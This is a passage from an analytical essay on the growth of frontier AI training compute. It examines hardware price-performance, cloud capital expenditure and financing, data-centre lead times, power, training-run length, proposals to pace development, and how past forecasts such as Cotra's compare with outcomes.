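| Performance per dollar, 32-bit, 2010–2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.39 times | 20% |
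| Performance per dollar, 16-bit, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.41 times | 21% |
| Performance per dollar, chips sold 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.49 times | 25% |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.62 times | 30% |

Small differences in the rate hardly matter, and growth of 1.37 times a year would also give 20%. The statistical uncertainty in the 49% estimate matters more, since its interval corresponds to shares from 19 to 31%. The uncertainty about how fast training compute grew also matters more. The interval for the largest language models runs from 3.1 to 7.3 times a year, and an improvement of 49% a year would make up 35% of the growth at the low end and 20% at the high end.

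The best measure for comparison with the years before 2010 is performance per dollar in a fixed number format, averaged over many generations of chips. Nordhaus followed the price of a standard computation for decades, so a modern equivalent should also hold the work constant and average over the jumps between generations. The 41% a year found by Del Sozzo and colleagues fits best and gives hardware a share of 21%. The true equivalent rate may be somewhat lower, perhaps nearer the 30% a year found for complete servers, because Nordhaus also counted the whole machine and the cost of running it.

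The 49% estimate is better suited to recent purchases than to historical comparisons, because it covers too few years and part of the gain depends on very short number formats. A 32-bit measure, such as the one in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, works better over long periods but misses much of the recent progress. Nvidia's peak 32-bit speed rose only about 20% between the H100 of 2022 and the latest Blackwell chips, because large training runs now rely on shorter formats.

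Hardware is improving by 41% a year. That is almost as fast as before 1980, when Nordhaus's figures imply 45% a year, but much slower than the 90% a year that followed.

Measuring hardware progress by speed per chip would give a misleading history of its share of growth in training compute. On that measure, the share has risen slightly, from about 20% between 1958 and NETtalk to 27% since 2018. Measured per dollar, it has fallen from 60–80% in the same early period to about 20% today.

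## What could stop spending from growing?

Spending on frontier training can keep growing at its recent pace for only a few more years, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Frontier developers have grown faster than the rest of the industry partly by taking a larger share of its chips, and that share can't exceed 100%. The industry's spending is close to 1% of world output. But that spending was still accelerating in late 2026, and several earlier forecasts had predicted a slowdown too soon.

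### A trillion dollars a year

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so their growth depends on what cloud companies build. Those companies report the cost as capital expenditure, their yearly spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI capital expenditure would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. That is almost 1% of world output, or the equivalent of 3% of US output. The large cloud companies had been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

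Spending has since grown faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Forecasts for 2027 differ mostly because they cover different companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives the research firm TrendForce's figures for nine American and Chinese companies. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the largest cloud companies, and IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) gives an estimate for all data centres.

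| Who spends | 2026 | 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion | Fitzgerald |
| Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | Telecompaper |
| The largest cloud companies | not given | over $1.3 trillion | S&P Global Ratings |
| All data centres | over $1 trillion | not given | IEEE ComSoc |

Some of the increase in spending pays for higher prices rather than more computing. Rising component costs account for roughly $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft was planning to spend, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026).

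The size of the economy would soon limit capital expenditure that grows 70% a year. If world output grows 3% a year, this expenditure would rise from 1% of output to 10% in about four and a half years, by early 2031. In the United States, investment in data centres, hardware and networking has already doubled as a share of GDP, from 0.7% to 1.4%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

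OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its computing power. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since new chips take months to install. OpenAI had 1.7 million, or 10 to 15% of those running.

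Adding Anthropic's chips brought the figure to 15 to 20%. The five best-equipped developers, which also include xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommending videos and advertisements.

Epoch AI works through an illustration of how quickly the room for growth could run out. Suppose two firms hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year. It doubles in about two and a half years, and after five years it is

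20% × (4/3)^5 = 84%

Epoch AI rounds this to about 80%. About seven months later the two firms would hold all of the world's compute, after which they could grow only as fast as the world total. Measured in logarithms, about a fifth of their growth in this example comes from their rising share, and the rest comes from the growth of world compute.

The room for growth could run out sooner if other developers grow as fast. Five developers that started with half of world compute would use all of it in about two and a half years. They are already competing for the same chips. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal raises Anthropic's share of world compute without raising the combined share of the five.

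World compute may also grow more slowly than in the illustration. New compute, the computing power of the AI chips sold in a period, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chips, Rubin. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

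If the world total grew 2.5 times a year, two firms that kept quadrupling would go from 20% to 80% of it in three years instead of five.

Capital expenditure growing 1.7 times a year, multiplied by performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year, gives 2.53, which is about the observed rate of 2.5. Hardware accounts for about 43% of the growth in new compute, compared with 25% of the growth in language models' training compute. The difference comes from developers taking a larger share of the chips and training for longer, both of which count as spending. Once that share and training time stop increasing, hardware's share of frontier growth would rise towards 43%, even if capital expenditure still grew 1.7 times a year.

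Frontier developers could then keep quadrupling their compute every year only if the whole industry did the same. Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure would have to more than double each year. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than half the present size of the US economy.

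### Cash and borrowing

Cloud companies have paid for most of the buildout with cash from their own businesses, and their spending has nearly caught up with that cash. Epoch AI compared capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, capital expenditure grew 70% a year and operating cash flow grew 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

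Epoch AI's trend lines showed Alphabet's spending overtaking its incoming cash at the start of 2027, and Meta's doing so in the third quarter of that year. But Fitzgerald reports that both companies, along with Amazon, already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they spent more than they took in. A regulatory fine and a build-up of chips for sale contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. Over the 12 months to September, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year before.

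A company can report healthy profits while its cash flow is negative, because it deducts the cost of a server from profits over several years. Google uses six years. At that rate, $600 billion of servers reduces profits by $100 billion a year, and buying the same amount the next year raises the annual deduction by another $100 billion. Profits can therefore look strong for some time after a company has spent the money, and then weaken for years if the expected revenue doesn't arrive.

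Shareholders may stop the growth before lenders do. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value the day after its October results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). That same week, Oracle forecast that its capital expenditure would fall in its 2029 financial year, and its shares rose by as much as 13% (Luo, 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期*). These reactions are weak evidence of how shareholders view spending, because Alphabet also reported slower growth in search and Oracle also promised more than $30 billion of free cash flow.

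Companies can also raise money from investors and lenders. Alphabet has sold $85 billion of new shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic, still a young company, announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

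About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that promise and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom supports. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with similar support from Google.

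Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, which seems right for deals of this size. But the partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. Anthropic's deals imply a cost of up to $45 billion a gigawatt, close to the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive has given as an upper estimate, according to The Information. At $45 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion, 18 times as much as the first round. Most of the first round relied on guarantees from two suppliers, and one of them, Google, is now spending more cash than it generates.

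### Building times and power

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for buildings and chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each step in getting them takes as a developer invests more in compute.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
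| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced fab | 4–5 years |

On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. The delay matters because investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so longer projects mean longer waits between decisions. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that lengthening lead times would delay it to about 2035. Average growth in the value of OpenAI's compute would then fall from about 2.3 times a year to 1.5.

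Builders have beaten some of these times. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Construction plans suggest that the record for computing power at a single site, which has been doubling every seven months, will grow more slowly. In a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2026, the record passes from Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, to a Google site with 2.0 million in October 2027, and then to Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. At that pace, the record would double about every ten months. Sites missing from the list could change this, since Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Developers can also train one model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

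Electricity is harder to add quickly than chips. ohsem.me (2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that data centres of all kinds will have about 155 gigawatts of power capacity worldwide in 2026, up 29%, or about 35 gigawatts, from the year before. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have a low double-digit number in 2027. If it reaches 12, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold before, and it will have added an average of 5 gigawatts a year, about a seventh of the estimated worldwide increase in 2026.

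Physical delays have begun to reduce planned spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Chip production also has bottlenecks, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips need, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. New processor fabs would not have relieved either shortage.

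### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but their length has a practical limit. Starting a run earlier gives a developer more computing time but commits it to older chips and training methods.

Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and technology improves at a logarithmic rate of g a year. A training run that lasts T years gets T years of computing, but its technology is only e^(−gT) times as good as what is available at the end. The product, T × e^(−gT), is greatest when T = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g years.

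Epoch AI estimates that each year, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, and hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35. The combined growth rate g is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty interval is 6 to 14 months. If training times keep growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

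A looser limit on training time delays the problem by about two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that runs can last up to a year. It finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year, but would have grown by a factor of only 3.2 if every run had lasted a year. The two trends meet in March 2029.

The limits covered so far roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Each year, world compute grows 2.5 to 3 times, leading developers' share of it grows by a third, and their training runs get 1.4 times as long. Multiplying the three gives 4.7 to 5.6. The growth in share and in run length must both end, which would leave growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year unless developers put a larger fraction of their chips into a single run. This estimate is rough because that fraction may already be changing.

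### What could keep spending growing

Customer demand has not limited spending so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the end of March and more than $47 billion by May. Its growth has slowed since then. Its third-quarter compute costs, at 58% of revenue, imply annualised revenue of about $68 billion. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reports.

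Developers can also shift more of their compute to final training runs, which use only a small part of it. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that this would let training compute keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if total compute grew more slowly.

Beyond that, the case for continued growth depends on AI speeding up the economy. If AI systems could do most work, investing far more in them would pay for itself. In GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI cites, the best amount to invest in AI today is $25 trillion. Epoch AI calls this result dubious, partly because the model largely leaves out construction time.

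Moderately faster economic growth would make little difference. If world output grew 10% a year instead of 3%, capital expenditure growing 70% a year would still rise from 1% of output to 10% in just over five years, about eight months later than with 3% growth. Its share of output would stay constant only if output also grew 70% a year.

### Slowing down by choice

Developers or governments could also limit growth deliberately. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government be able to block risky training runs and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that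 month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards.

These proposals would slow the development of stronger models without directly capping spending. Suppose a developer increases training compute fivefold every 12 months, and a wait delays each new run by two or three months. Growth would fall from 5 times a year to between 3.6 and 4 times. The real effect could be smaller, because chips already on order would keep arriving during the wait and could make the next run larger. Most capital expenditure might not change, since cloud companies also build to serve existing models and other customers.

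A stronger limit could reduce investment by lowering expected revenue. Fitzgerald predicts that four companies will spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing". But existing contracts would soften the effect in the short run. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

### Earlier warnings

People began predicting limits on compute growth soon after researchers first measured it. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run, and physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. But it thought growth could continue for several more years, because the largest runs still cost a tiny fraction of what the world spent on hardware.

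OpenAI was right that there was plenty of room for higher spending, but training compute soon stopped doubling every 3.4 months, as the stall Lyzhov identified had suggested, and grew more slowly. Capital expenditure on AI is now about as large as the world's hardware budget was in 2018. Physical limits have not yet stopped chips from improving.

In a 2022 report also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued that cost, the supply of chips and engineering difficulties would prevent training compute from continuing to double every 3.4 months. They were clearly right about that rate. Had it continued from AlphaGo Zero until July 2025, the largest run would have needed nearly 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. It would have cost about $60 trillion, more than half of a year's world output, if we scale up the estimated cost of GPT-3 and allow for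 41% more computing per dollar each year. But we can't predict the next growth rate just by ruling out the old one, and training compute for frontier language models still grew about fivefold a year.

Forecasts of a slowdown in capital expenditure have been less accurate. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight cloud companies would spend over $420 billion that year and over $520 billion in 2026, which implied that growth would fall from 61% to about 24%. A year later, TrendForce expected spending by the same companies plus ByteDance to grow 106% in 2026. Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

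Epoch AI's forecast about lead times has also done poorly so far. It started from a growth rate of 2.2 times a year in OpenAI's compute spending and predicted a slowdown soon, but that spending has since tripled each year. Most of the delay it predicted falls in the 2030s, though, so the forecast could still turn out to be right. So could the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, which argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

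## Would compute double every two years if only hardware improved?

Compute would double roughly every two years in the long run if only hardware improved. If spending stopped growing after inflation, the compute developers could buy would grow only as fast as price-performance, which has improved by an average of 41% a year for Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007. At that rate, compute would double every two years. Other measures of hardware progress give doubling times of 1.7 to 2.6 years. Growth would probably take several years to slow that far, because chips bought earlier keep working.

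| Yearly growth in price-performance | Doubling time with flat real spending | Doubling time if spending grows 3% a year | Increase over ten years with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 times | 2.6 years | 2.4 years | 14-fold |
| 1.37 times | 2.2 years | 2.0 years | 23-fold |
| 1.41 times | 2.0 years | 1.9 years | 31-fold |
| 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 54-fold |

The lowest rate is Epoch AI's estimate for complete servers, and the highest is its estimate for chips sold since 2023. If spending also grew 3% a year, about as fast as the economy, the doubling time would be only one to three months shorter.

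All of these rates are far below the current one. Training compute for frontier language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and another 10,000-fold increase would take 27 years at 41% a year.

The table also assumes that training runs stop getting longer and that developers stop taking a larger share of the world's chips. Both trends count as spending, and both could continue for a while after the industry's purchases levelled off.

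### Why growth would slow gradually

Flat spending still adds new chips every year to the compute stock, the total computing power in existence. For this reason Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to hit a wall if capital expenditure stops growing. Leaving aside chips that owners retire,

growth of the stock = 1 + (new compute in the year / stock at the start of the year)

Suppose new compute has grown 2.5 times a year for many years. If last year brought 1 unit, the year before brought 0.4 units, the one before that 0.16, and so on. These amounts add up to a stock of 1.67 units.

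Spending then stops growing, while price-performance keeps growing 1.4-fold a year. The same money buys 1.4 units in the first year, which raises the stock 1.84-fold, from 1.67 to 3.07 units. In the second year it buys 1.96 units, and the stock grows 1.64-fold.

| Year of flat spending | Growth of stock, no retirements | Chips last six years | Chips last four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 times | 1.84 times | 1.82 times |
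| 2 | 1.64 times | 1.63 times | 1.61 times |
| 3 | 1.55 times | 1.54 times | 1.49 times |
| 4 | 1.49 times | 1.48 times | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.46 times | 1.44 times | 1.40 times |
| 6 | 1.44 times | 1.40 times | 1.40 times |

If no hardware is retired, growth falls toward 1.4 times a year but never reaches it. The stock grows sevenfold in the first four years, compared with 3.8-fold if growth had dropped to 1.4 at once. It eventually becomes about 2.1 times as large as it would have been with an immediate drop, a gain equal to a little over two years of hardware progress.

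Retirements make little difference at first because the oldest chips were bought when the industry was buying far less compute, but they end the slowdown sooner. Growth is exactly 1.4x a year from the sixth year on if chips last six years, and from the fourth year on if they last four.

All this depends on spending staying at its peak. If spending fell by half and then stayed flat, the stock would grow only 1.42-fold in the first year, so the slowdown would not be gradual. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, thinks something like this is more likely than a plateau. In the essay's comments, he predicts a painful slump in the early 2030s if AI doesn't pay off, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

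Data centres can also outlast the chips inside them. Nesov imagines a company spending $200 billion every two years, with $140 billion going to computing hardware and $60 billion to buildings, power and cooling. Once the company could reuse its older sites, it could put the whole $200 billion into hardware and get 43% more compute. This increase would happen only once, and only if new chips stopped needing different power and cooling systems.

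### One run can outgrow the stock

A single training run can grow faster than the world's stock of AI computing power by using a larger share of it. GPT-4.5 used at most 100,000 H100 chips, about 1.5% of the computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2024. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If the world total grew from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million a year later, Colossus 2 would hold 3% of it.

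Suppose spending stays flat for five years while the largest run's share of the stock quadruples, growing 1.32-fold a year. Using the growth rates without retirements, the run's compute would grow 2.4-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the fifth. Its doubling time would lengthen from about five months today to nine months in the first year and about 13 in the fifth. Over the five years, its compute would grow 41-fold, compared with 5.4-fold from hardware progress alone.

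The main drawback of using a larger share of the world's AI chips for one training run is that those chips can't serve customers or run experiments at the same time. They are also spread across many sites, which makes them harder to use together. Still, a developer could go from using 3% of the stock to 12% without using most of the world's chips, so growth in the largest runs' compute might not slow to a two-year doubling time until well after the industry's spending had levelled off.

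### Can chips keep improving this fast?

The long-run answer assumes that price-performance keeps growing at its past rate. That growth has several sources, and some of them could run out:

operations per dollar = transistors per area of silicon × operations per transistor × area of silicon per dollar

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, for a fixed number format, transistor density has grown by a factor of about 1.25 a year and better chip design has contributed another factor of about 1.1. The commenter expects density to grow by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 a year until 2045, even with new lithography machines that can print finer circuits. These are one informed person's estimates, not an industry roadmap. Nesov goes further and says that growth in transistors per chip has mostly stopped, though price-performance has kept improving.

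When transistor progress slows, computing performance doesn't have to slow as much. Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, points out in *Transformative AI and Compute* that processor speeds stopped keeping up with Moore's law around 2005. AI researchers then made large gains by switching to a different kind of chip. But it's hard to count on another switch bringing gains that large, and some of the more recent gains can't be repeated.

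Tensor cores are the clearest example. Between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, 16-bit performance per dollar rose 24-fold. Without the one-time jump from tensor cores, it would have risen about sixfold, or 22% a year, doubling every 3.4 years.

The speed gained from using shorter numbers also has a definite limit. From 8 bits, their length can be halved only three more times, to 4, 2 and 1. Even if training worked with single bits, which seems unlikely, those halvings would double speed three times, equal to about six years of progress at 41% a year.

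Nesov is wary of arguments like these because he suspects that Moore's law has always consisted largely of one-time gains, with people noticing different ones at different times. That is a good reason not to assume that progress will stop when a known source runs out, though the next source may not be as large.

### Power and research budgets

Electricity could slow the growth in compute per dollar even if chips kept getting cheaper. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to a May 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Ben Cottier* page. The other 40% is assumed here to rise and fall with electricity use, which is roughly true of buildings, cooling and power equipment.

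If server performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and computing per watt by 1.34, as it recently has, compute per dollar for the whole site grows by about 1.38 a year over ten years, close to the rate for servers alone. If computing per watt grew by only 1.2 a year, the rate for the whole site would drop to 1.28, and compute would double every 2.8 years. Energy efficiency therefore matters beyond its effect on the electricity bill, because a chip that needs more power also needs more building around it.

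A more serious worry is that hardware progress may depend on rising spending. Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, and each generation of factories has cost more than the last. If AI companies stopped increasing their purchases, compute would grow more slowly, and chips might also improve more slowly, which would reduce compute growth further.

A reply to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* estimates that spending on chip factories would have to grow about a sixth as fast as it has to stay at a constant share of the economy. In the extreme case where all past gains in price-performance came from that spending, a doubling time of 3.5 years would lengthen to about 20. If only half of a 41% yearly gain depended on factory spending, and that half slowed sixfold, price-performance would still grow 22% a year and double every 3.5 years.

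Epoch AI's sales figures offer a weak test of whether chip progress depends on AI spending. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while price-performance grew 49% a year, not much above its long-run rate. So chip progress doesn't closely follow AI spending from year to year. But new chips take years to develop, and Nesov argues that most of the research paid for by the current boom hasn't yet reached the market. If he is right, the benefits could arrive just as spending levels off, and hardware could improve quickly in the early 2030s before flat research budgets slowed it.

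### More compute for the same money

Sellers could also charge less. Nvidia's prices are about four times its production costs, and tight supply helps keep them there. If buyers stopped spending more each year, competition would probably push prices down. Halving the price of servers would cut the cost of a whole data centre by 30% and raise compute per dollar by 43%, about as much as one year of normal hardware progress.

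Nesov considers a more extreme case in which 90% of an H100 server's price is profit and all of that profit disappears. The complete system would then cost about 62% less, a gain worth less than three years of progress. Lower margins would make a large difference in the first few years of flat spending but would barely change the growth rate over several decades.

Google and Amazon already avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI notes that Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which should put some pressure on Nvidia's prices.

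More specialised chips could also bring real technical gains. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares AI with Bitcoin mining, where chips built for one fixed calculation are orders of magnitude more efficient than ordinary processors. AI has no single fixed calculation, and researchers keep changing their models. Heim thinks gains of that size would be possible if researchers settled on one model design. Until then, a chipmaker risks building a highly specialised chip that is useless for the next kind of model.

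AI may also help design better chips. In the commenter's breakdown, design has contributed growth of only about 1.1 times a year. If AI doubled that pace in logarithmic terms, a yearly gain of 41% would rise to 55%, and the doubling time would fall from 2.0 years to 1.6. That would help, but compute would still grow much more slowly than it does now. AI could do more if it also sped up manufacturing, but factories have to build and test things physically, so progress there is likely to be slower.

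### Slow, middle and fast cases

The cases below combine these possibilities by assigning a rate to each source of progress, starting from the commenter's estimates. "Silicon per dollar" depends on both manufacturing costs and sellers' margins.

| Case | Transistor density | Chip design and number formats | Silicon per dollar | Price-performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.10 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.21 times | 3.6 years |
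| Middle | 1.15 times | 1.10 times | 1.10 times | 1.39 times | 2.1 years |
| Fast | 1.25 times | 1.15 times | 1.10 times | 1.58 times | 1.5 years |

In the slow case, transistors improve at the slowest rate in the commenter's range, gains from lower-precision number formats mostly run out, and wafers get harder to make. Compute then rises sevenfold in ten years. In the fast case, transistor density keeps growing at its past pace while AI or specialisation speeds up design, and compute rises about 98-fold. In the middle case, it rises 27-fold.

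The middle case seems the most likely for the first ten years or so, partly because chip prices include so much profit that they have room to fall. It would be hard to sustain for longer. The commenter's 1.10 for silicon per dollar includes a fourfold fall in price as Nvidia's margin shrinks over about twenty years. Without the shrinking margin, manufacturing costs improve by only about 5% a year. Price-performance would then grow by a factor of 1.33 a year and double every 2.4 years. Over several decades, the doubling time is therefore more likely to be longer than two years than shorter.

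### Cotra's 2020 forecast

People have been forecasting a period of slower, hardware-led growth for years. The best-known example is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train an AI system with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

Under the assumptions summarised in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run is assumed to double every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

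Until spending reaches the limit, these rates imply that training compute grows by a factor of 1.87 a year, doubling every 13 months. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra assumed would expand by 3% a year. Compute then grows by a factor of 1.36 a year, doubling every 2.3 years. If spending starts at $1 billion for a run in 2025, as Cotra assumed, it would reach the limit in the early 2040s. Growth would begin to slow before then, because her curves flatten as they approach their limits.

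The hardware assumption is a little more optimistic than the evidence Cotra gave for it. As Heim describes it, her report lists ways in which price-performance could improve 144-fold in about 20 years:

- better transistors, 3-fold
- chip designs suited to AI, including shorter numbers, 6-fold
- three kinds of cost saving that become possible when chips change more slowly, 2-fold each

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is 28% a year, a doubling time of 2.8 years instead of 2.5. Cost savings make up 42% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Without them, the gain would be 18-fold, a doubling time of 4.8 years.

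So far, though, chips have done better than Cotra assumed. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that halving prices every 2.5 years for 50 years was too optimistic. That criticism may still prove right, since it concerns a much longer period than we have seen. The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was fairly close on spending and operations per dollar. She left out the growth in training time, which has since accounted for about a third of the growth in compute.

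A 2022 forecasting tournament did much worse on spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's results with Cotra's model. The median forecast among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million and that spending would then double only every 8.4 years. With spending growing that slowly, most of the growth in compute would have come from hardware almost immediately. GPT-4 had already cost about $40 million in 2023, and GPT-4.5 cost roughly ten times as much.

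### The return to Moore's law

In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected training compute without forecasting spending and hardware separately. They assumed that compute would keep doubling every six months for a while and then return to doubling about every 20 months, as it had before 2010.

To decide when this would happen, they used three scenarios for the cost of computing.

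| Scenario | Time for cost to fall tenfold | Implied doubling time of price-performance | How long fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 3.6 years | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 2.1 years | about 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 1.2 years | about 18 years | 5% |

Faster hardware progress makes the boom last longer, since developers can increase compute for more years before the cost becomes too high. In the most heavily weighted scenario, the boom ends in about 2030.

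Training compute doubled every 20 months before 2010, but budgets and running times changed along with hardware, so that rate doesn't show how fast compute would grow from hardware alone. In the bearish scenario, where price-performance doubles every 3.6 years, spending would have to keep growing by about 25% a year for compute to double every 20 months. Even if price-performance grew 41% a year, spending would have to rise 7 or 8% a year.

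Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla said they were extrapolating past trends and didn't expect the result to be a good prediction. They thought Moore's law might well break down, and that compute would double substantially more slowly than every 20 months once budgets grew only with the economy.

Their published results show even faster growth. The median path rises from 10^40.79 FLOP in 2070 to 10^43.32 in 2080, doubling every 14 months. Fast growth ends between 2030 and 2040, so the formula they describe should have brought growth close to the 20-month rate by the 2070s. The simulation therefore probably differs from the description. Either way, the later figures in the projection are too high to show what hardware-led growth would look like.

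The near-term projections were too low. The median projection for 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 95% interval reaching 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4, released that July, was trained with 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Newer forecasts

Nesov's 2025 essay comes closest to the calculation at the start of this section. He estimates that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing 3.55 times a year and price-performance about 1.4 times a year. He checks the price-performance figure against complete systems. Clusters of H100 chips cost about $45,000 for every 10^15 operations per second, and the next generation cost about $22,000 two years later, an improvement of roughly 1.42 times a year.

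If funding stops growing after a $140 billion system in 2028, compute growth falls back to a factor of 1.4 a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov later moved that date to about 2045. The largest technology companies in 2025 could afford three to four times as much capital expenditure, after inflation, as the largest projects of the dot-com boom 25 years earlier. Allowing for similar growth after 2028, he and the commenter agreed that spending would grow about 1.1 times a year. Combined with hardware progress, this would make compute grow 1.55 times a year and double every 19 months. The correction seems fair, since companies and economies grow, but it means that hardware would supply only about three-quarters of the growth in compute.

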